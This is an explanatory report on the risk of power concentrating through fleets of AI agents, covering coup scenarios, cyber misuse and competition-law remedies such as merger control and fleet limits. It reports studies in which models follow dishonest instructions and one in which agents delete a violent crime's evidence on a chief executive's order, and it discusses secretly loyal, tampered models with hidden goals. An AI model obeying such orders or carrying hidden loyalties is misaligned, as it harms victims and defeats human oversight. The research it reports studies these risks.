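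A large workforce also makes secrets hard to keep. If each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, a plan known to ten people has a 95% chance of staying secret, while a plan known to a thousand has a 0.7% chance. A company that replaces its employees with AI agents because they are cheaper may unintentionally lose most of its potential whistleblowers. The few people left in charge are then easier for someone else to bribe, threaten or replace.

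The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, however, because most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb and so could not refuse to work on one.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers. Governments or companies could build AI systems to be openly loyal to a leader instead of to the law. Someone could tamper with a system's training to make it secretly loyal to them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that would help them plan and stage a coup. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two works are not independent assessments.

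Some coups have needed very few people even without AI. 80,000 Hours cites one by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Small forces can succeed when everyone else hesitates to intervene, but the new rulers still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders afterward. So the need for cooperation may have made it less difficult to seize power than to keep it, and AI agents could reduce that need in both cases.

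A fleet would be useful in such a scheme only if its agents obeyed unlawful orders, control of it brought political or coercive power, and rivals and other states failed to stop its controllers.

### Would agents obey unlawful orders?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI models follow dishonest instructions. Participants saw a series of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some wrote instructions for another person or a model to report for them. A second experiment used the same design for declaring taxable income. When told to be completely dishonest, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. The models complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment.

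If a scheme needs five people and each independently has a 40% chance of going along, all five will agree about 1% of the time. Five copies of one model may all comply almost as often as a single copy does. The 1% figure is an underestimate for real conspiracies, because leaders choose helpers they expect to be willing.

Leaders may get dishonest results without ordering them. In a die-roll experiment, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, the managers at the insurer with 300 claims agents asked for lower costs and left the method to the agents.

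Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating. Such a ban could help an honest company control its staff, but a dishonest leader could remove it.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a far more serious offence than reporting a false die roll. An agent that monitored messages at a fictional company saw signs that the chief executive had badly injured an employee who had discovered fraud. The chief executive then told the agent to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models, and the agent obeyed in 105 of the 160 runs.

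The models varied widely around this average, with seven obeying every time and four never obeying. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always deleted the messages, while its newer GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both studies tested, complied with 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls but never helped to cover up the injury. So a model's willingness to cheat in small matters does not reliably predict how it will respond to a violent crime. Rivasseau's results come from a single scenario, which some models may have recognised as a test, and developers have since released newer models.

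*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused more than 90% of requests that plainly violated the laws of war. It warns that these refusals might not hold up in long exchanges or when agents work more independently. An agent may also see only a small, innocent-looking part of a plan, as the workers on the Manhattan Project did.

Models can therefore be trained to refuse to take part in serious crimes, which qualifies the cooperation argument. But this protects people mainly from deployers. The developer's leaders could remove the refusals, and a government could press them to do so, much as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic. Agents' unreliability may also offer some protection. 80,000 Hours suggests that people seeking power would hesitate to depend on AI that might turn on them.

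### Does a commercial fleet give anyone political power?

Most fleets would be of little use to someone trying to control a country. Stopping the 200 trucks Aurora hopes to have by the end of the year would not threaten anyone's food supply. A developer whose software drove half of all trucks could threaten to stop deliveries, which would do a great deal of damage, but it could not govern because it would have no means of defending its offices against the police.

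Wealth is a slower route. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company is close to this. Walmart has the largest revenue, equal to about 0.6% of world economic output, and even that overstates its size because most of the revenue pays for the goods it sells.

Developers whose models work inside governments have a more direct route to power. A secretly loyal model on the Pentagon's AI platform could give biased advice to defense staff. 80,000 Hours says that researchers have already trained models with hidden goals, but that these examples are basic and easy to detect. Hidden goals may be harder to detect in future, particularly if one developer's models are much better than those available to auditors.

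An AI system that gives advice is still far from commanding weapons. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. If armies came to rely on such weapons, whoever controlled the software could have coercive power that control of a trucking fleet doesn't provide.

A head of government would be better placed than a chief executive to exploit concentrated control of AI agents, because governments already command armed forces. Leaders could require military AI agents to obey them personally. They could also take over a heavily automated company more easily than one that depended on thousands of employees who might quit. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

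### Would rivals and other states stop it?

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that a government can act against a developer when comparable models are available, but it took about seven months, which would be much too slow during a coup. Rival developers could help stop a coup only if they knew what was happening and had agents or influence in the right places. If one company's model ran all of an army's systems, a competitor's equally good model would not be an immediate obstacle to a coup.

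Other countries sometimes intervene to reverse a coup. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, and French troops put him back in office within days. No foreign army is likely to reverse a coup in a country with nuclear weapons.

The disagreement is largely about how far ahead one developer could get. 80,000 Hours worries that the first company to automate AI research might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. It also accepts that better models might speed up research only a little, in which case several developers would stay close together and none could overpower the rest. Today's developers are close competitors, which makes an early takeover by one company less likely, but they might not stay close after AI research is automated. Competition between companies would do little to stop a president who controlled the military's agents, whichever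 company had supplied them.

### Harm from widely available agents

Wider access to powerful agents would weaken any one leader's position, but it would also help criminals. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

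The NCSC said these attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could use widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Open models and resold access both let attackers avoid a developer's screening. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers access they could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

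The NCSC also reported that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency published no count, so the size of the increase is unknown. The security company Sophos explains in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can show, though it sells protection against them.

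A developer that hosts its own model can at least remove some of these users. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

The number of bans does not show how well the screening works, because nobody knows how many misusers Anthropic missed or how many opened another account. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models. The NCSC expects most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It adds that open release makes it easier to build tools for defense as well as attack.

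Screening would probably do least against the most capable attackers, like states, because they can develop their own models or steal someone else's. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's chief executive said that three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power supplies, could be traced to hostile states.

80,000 Hours considers concentrated power one of the world's most pressing problems, but it takes the case for concentration seriously. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make biological weapons. A sole developer would also face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these risks, and that a race to become the sole developer might make everyone more reckless before anyone won.

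### Comparing the two risks

| | Seizure of power by a fleet's controllers | Misuse by many small users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | No known case using AI agents | Already happening, but nobody knows how often |
| Severity | Could affect a whole country or more | So far mostly one organisation at a time, with a small chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic |
| Reversibility | Possibly very hard to undo | Organisations can usually repair computer systems, but nobody can undo deaths |

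The claim about reversibility is the main reason to give the first risk so much weight. Strikes and uprisings work partly because rulers need people's labor and soldiers may refuse to shoot. 80,000 Hours argues that if agents did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have little effect, and a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. This would require far more automation than exists today. A coup that used today's agents would still depend on people and could fail for the same reasons as other coups.

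Suppose that misuse by small users costs a country $10 billion a year, and that people would consider a permanent dictatorship as bad as losing $10 trillion. The two risks would be equally serious if the chance of such a dictatorship were 0.1% a year. At 1%, dictatorship would be ten times as serious a risk as misuse by small users, and at 0.01%, a tenth as serious. Nobody can tell from experiments on obedience or counts of cyberattacks which of these probabilities is right, so anyone who ranks the two risks is relying on judgment about how capable AI will become and how well political institutions will hold up.

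Concentration could help somewhat against small-scale misuse, because a criminal needs only one careless supplier. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of screening badly, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 65% with ten. But criminals can already download capable open-weight models and use them without being screened. Reducing the number of companies that host closed models would therefore deny criminals only the capabilities that open models lack.

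The gap between open-weight models and the most advanced models may still matter a great deal. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published on December 1, is about progress in the most advanced models. Carefully screening who uses those models is valuable for as long as open-weight models lag behind them. This does not require a single developer. Three developers that all screened well could keep out the same criminals, and customers and governments could turn to another developer if one developer's leaders abused their position.

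## Can law keep control from concentrating?

Competition law can help customers and governments keep a choice of developers, but it works slowly and seldom breaks up a dominant technology company. It helps least when a developer has won all its customers without buying a rival. Limits on the number of vehicles restrict fleets more directly, though they can protect whichever company entered the market first.

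### Merger control

Merger control lets officials block an acquisition or attach conditions to it. It can apply to any layer, from chips to taxis, but only when one company buys another.

In February 2022 the chip company Nvidia gave up its purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the deal. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the FTC is now reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of essential designs while competing in data center chips itself. Blocking a merger can stop a powerful company from buying control of technology its competitors need, but the existing owner can still misuse that control.

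Some important deals don't get automatic review because the companies' sales are too low. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase could tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Bologa explains that the EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Hugging Face's yearly revenue is only $150 million. Nvidia went to court over the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the start-up Run:ai, which was below that threshold. The ruling is due in December 2026.

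Reviews cost time, and a start-up that large companies cannot buy may find it harder to raise money.

### Bans on exclusive supply

The law can ban exclusive supply contracts between companies in different layers of the industry. Google had long paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI, as Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) reported in *Judge rules Google must share some search data*. Google may still pay for placement if the deal is not exclusive.

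The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in the Google search case in February 2026 to seek stronger remedies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google appealed too. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, which would be more than six years after the government sued. Singapore moved much faster in 2018, when it ordered Grab to let its drivers work for other apps about six months after Grab bought Uber's local business.

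Exclusive deals can also be useful. A developer may hesitate to pay for redesigning a truck's brakes and steering if its competitors can then use the same truck.

### Interoperability and data portability

Interoperability means one company's product works with another's. Data portability means customers can take their records with them when they leave. Both mainly affect developers and agent platforms, and they make it easier for customers to switch.

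Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. A technical committee receives complaints and advises on matters such as data-sharing terms and which competitors qualify (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend these duties during the appeal because they were "still months away" from taking effect (MLex, 2026). By October Google was complaining that the government wanted more than the court had ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). A competitor that needed the data in September 2025 could have gone out of business while waiting for it.

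The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for the largest platforms, which officials can enforce without first proving a monopoly case. In March 2025 the European Commission issued two decisions under the DMA specifying how Apple must open iPhone functions to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. Apple appealed. It had already withheld some new features from European customers, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, saying that the DMA could compromise security.

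Portability would cover the instructions, logs and stored history of the insurer's 300 claims agents, but the insurer would still have to retest the agents on the new model. Switching a truck to another driving system is harder, because the evidence that a driving system is safe depends on the particular sensors and brakes it uses. A standard connection between trucks and driving systems would make a refit cheaper, but the new developer would still have to prove that the combination was safe.

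### Separating the platform from the operator

Separation stops a company that controls an essential service from competing with the customers who depend on it. The best-known US example is AT&T, which owned most local telephone networks and also sold long-distance calls. The government sued in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than 60% over the next ten years.

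Courts have been much less willing to break up technology companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes how Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to make it sell its Android operating system if other remedies failed. In 2026 another judge told Google to open up its advertising technology but did not break up the business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

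Separation can also make fleets less safe. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could recall cars, change their software and send staff to move them without negotiating with anyone. Three companies sharing those jobs might have taken longer.

### Equal terms for every customer

An equal-access duty lets one company keep a bottleneck but requires it to serve everyone on the same terms. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ruled on a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals other railroads needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The court let the group survive as long as it admitted any other railroad on reasonable terms, so nobody had to build a second set of bridges. The AT&T settlement likewise required the new local companies to connect every long-distance company equally.

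The European Commission has recently applied this idea to AI. It ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants while an investigation continued, according to *AI agents*, a summary of a July 2026 opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

If the law requires a dominant developer to treat its customers equally, someone has to decide what counts as equal. The developer could charge every carrier the same price but give favored carriers software updates a month early, or answer their calls first. A regulator would need to monitor all of this for as long as the duty lasted.

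### Limits on vehicles and permits

Governments can also limit how many vehicles operate, or decide which companies may run them. New York City limited ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, after their number grew from about 12,600 to about 80,000 in three years (Insurance Journal, 2018). The city wanted to reduce congestion and raise drivers' pay, not to protect competition.

The limit did control the number of vehicles. The city had 120,126 licensed for-hire vehicles of all kinds in August 2019 and 103,618 in February 2026, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Service stayed reasonably good even though trips had risen. The average wait for an Uber or Lyft was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes since 2018. This may be partly because Uber now passes some requests to yellow taxis, including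 more than 800,000 in Manhattan in one recent month.

Competition did not improve. Two smaller app companies, Juno and Via, had stopped offering rides in the city by the end of 2021, leaving Uber and Lyft as the only large companies. Both exits may have had other causes, but the limit on the total number of vehicles did not prevent them.

One US limit on robotaxis mainly restricts Zoox, a challenger to Waymo. Companies need federal approval for driverless cars without traditional controls such as a steering wheel (Transport Topics, *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). In July 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 such cars a year into service for two years, the most the law permits (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The limit does not apply to Waymo's current cars because they have steering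 wheels. It may not last, since NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes rule changes that could make this approval unnecessary.

London's transport authority approved a year's trial of up to 15 supervised cars from Uber and the developer Wayve (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). A London Assembly committee wants the authority to have permanent power to issue and withdraw permits and limit fleets (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). But permits don't necessarily restrain the largest operator. In August 2026, California let Waymo expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service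 across California*, 2026).

### Trucks with one developer, taxis with one operator

Suppose 400 carriers each run 0.25% of a country's driverless trucks, and all the trucks use one developer's software. The HHI for carriers is 400 × 0.25² = 25. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, so merging two of these carriers would add only 0.125. If one carrier bought 99 others, it would run 25% of the trucks, but the HHI would still be only 644. US guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. Officials would therefore have little reason to object to any of these deals.

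The HHI for software would stay at 10,000, the score for a complete monopoly. Even officials who looked at the software market might find no merger to review, because the developer could have won its customers one subscription at a time. US law doesn't prohibit a monopoly that a company gained simply by having a better product.

Now suppose one company runs all the driverless taxis in a city. The table shows what each tool could do in the two cases.

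| Tool | One developer, 400 carriers | One taxi operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merger control | Stops the developer from buying a new rival or a major truck maker | Stops the operator from buying a new rival |
| Ban on exclusive supply | Lets truck makers offer other driving systems | Lets charging sites and booking apps serve other fleets |
| Interoperability and portability | Makes it cheaper to refit trucks and move data | Lets riders book the cars through several apps |
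| Separation | Stops the developer from hauling freight in competition with its customers | Puts the cars and the booking app under different owners |
| Equal terms | Gives small carriers the same prices and updates as large ones | Lets every booking app send trips to the cars |
| Fleet limit | Works only if it counts trucks by software | Works only if it counts cars by operator |

In the trucking case, equal terms would help small carriers most. If the developer gave its largest customer 10 cents a mile off, the discount would be about twice the 5.1-cent difference in truck spending between large and small truckload fleets today. But equal terms would not stop a developer with no competitors from charging every carrier nearly $1.20 a mile, as in the earlier cost example.

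Officials could also split the developer in two. This would be simpler than dividing a factory, because both new companies could keep a complete copy of the software and compete on price from the first day. But both copies would start with the same faults, so the split would at first do little to prevent a failure that stopped every truck.

For taxis, it matters greatly whether a city limits the total number of cars or the number each operator can run. If a city allows 1,200 driverless cars in total and the first operator already has 1,200, nobody else can enter. New York's limit does less to block competitors because drivers hold many of the licenses and can take their cars to another app. A limit of 600 cars per operator would leave room for a second company. In the city from the ride-hailing example, splitting the 1,200 cars between two companies would add only about 20 seconds to the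 average pickup. But if no second company came, the city would have half as many taxis.

### What would these rules cost?

Having several developers means paying for research several times. Aurora spends about $840 million a year on research. If a single developer spent that much and its software drove 100,000 trucks, each covering 225,000 miles a year, research would cost 3.7 cents a mile. If two developers each spent that much and split the trucks, it would cost 7.5 cents. The extra cost is small next to the 70 cents a mile that competition might save in the earlier example. But with only 10,000 trucks, research would cost 37 cents a mile with one developer and 75 cents with two. Forcing a split early could therefore do more harm than good, although waiting gives the leader time to become harder to challenge.

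A large developer also sees more of the rare accidents it can learn from, and it has more reason to invest in safety. Authorities could preserve part of this advantage by having competitors share accident data, but agreements between competitors can break competition law. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them. The EU's antitrust chief argued at the time that competition reduces the risks from AI. That is more likely to be true when customers can tell which product is safer, which is difficult when failures happen once in ten million miles.

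Rules can also delay vehicles that might save lives. Each Waymo car currently drives roughly 50,000 miles a year, and US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a city kept 1,000 robotaxis off the road for a year, and those cars would have replaced human driving mile for mile without killing anyone, the limit would lead to about 0.6 additional deaths. The number of additional injuries would be larger, and delaying millions of vehicles would do far more harm.

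Existing companies can also use regulation to keep out competitors. Waymo was operating in ten other US cities by June 2026, but opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions kept it out of New York, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). In 2023 a judge blocked the city's plan to issue unlimited licenses for electric ride-hailing cars, a plan the Taxi Workers Alliance had opposed (Streetsblog NYC, 2023). Drivers had good reason to fear losing income, but limiting newcomers also gives passengers less choice. Limits that expire after a few years, with permits reserved for new operators, would protect incumbents less, though incumbents would lobby to renew the limits.

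### What competition authorities have done so far

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has studied AI agents most closely. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. However the three companies divide that share, the HHI is at least 2,352 (3 × 28²), well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The 84% figure includes assistants that consumers use for free, so it is a poor guide to who supplies businesses with fleets of agents.

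The French competition authority considers it easier to start selling agents than to expand. A new company can rent a model or use an open one, but Google can put its agent into products that people already use. A personal history stored with one agent also makes it harder to switch to another. The authority recommends open standards and easier transfer of data between agents. It prefers to enforce existing law and issue guidance before anyone writes new rules, and wants any new rules to come from the EU. It also asks the European Commission, as part of the Commission's continuing investigation of cloud computing, to consider whether the DMA should cover online marketplaces that distribute AI models (Autorité de la concurrence).

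Apart from the order against Meta and the limits on Gemini's distribution, most of this work still consists of studies and inquiries. G7 competition authorities met in Paris on December 4, 2026, to discuss the inputs AI companies need, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

No competition authority appears to have brought a case about driverless fleets. Transport and safety regulators have made the main decisions, and they mostly ask whether the vehicles are safe and how they affect traffic and drivers. A safety agency could approve each of a developer's trucks without asking how many carriers depend on that developer's software.
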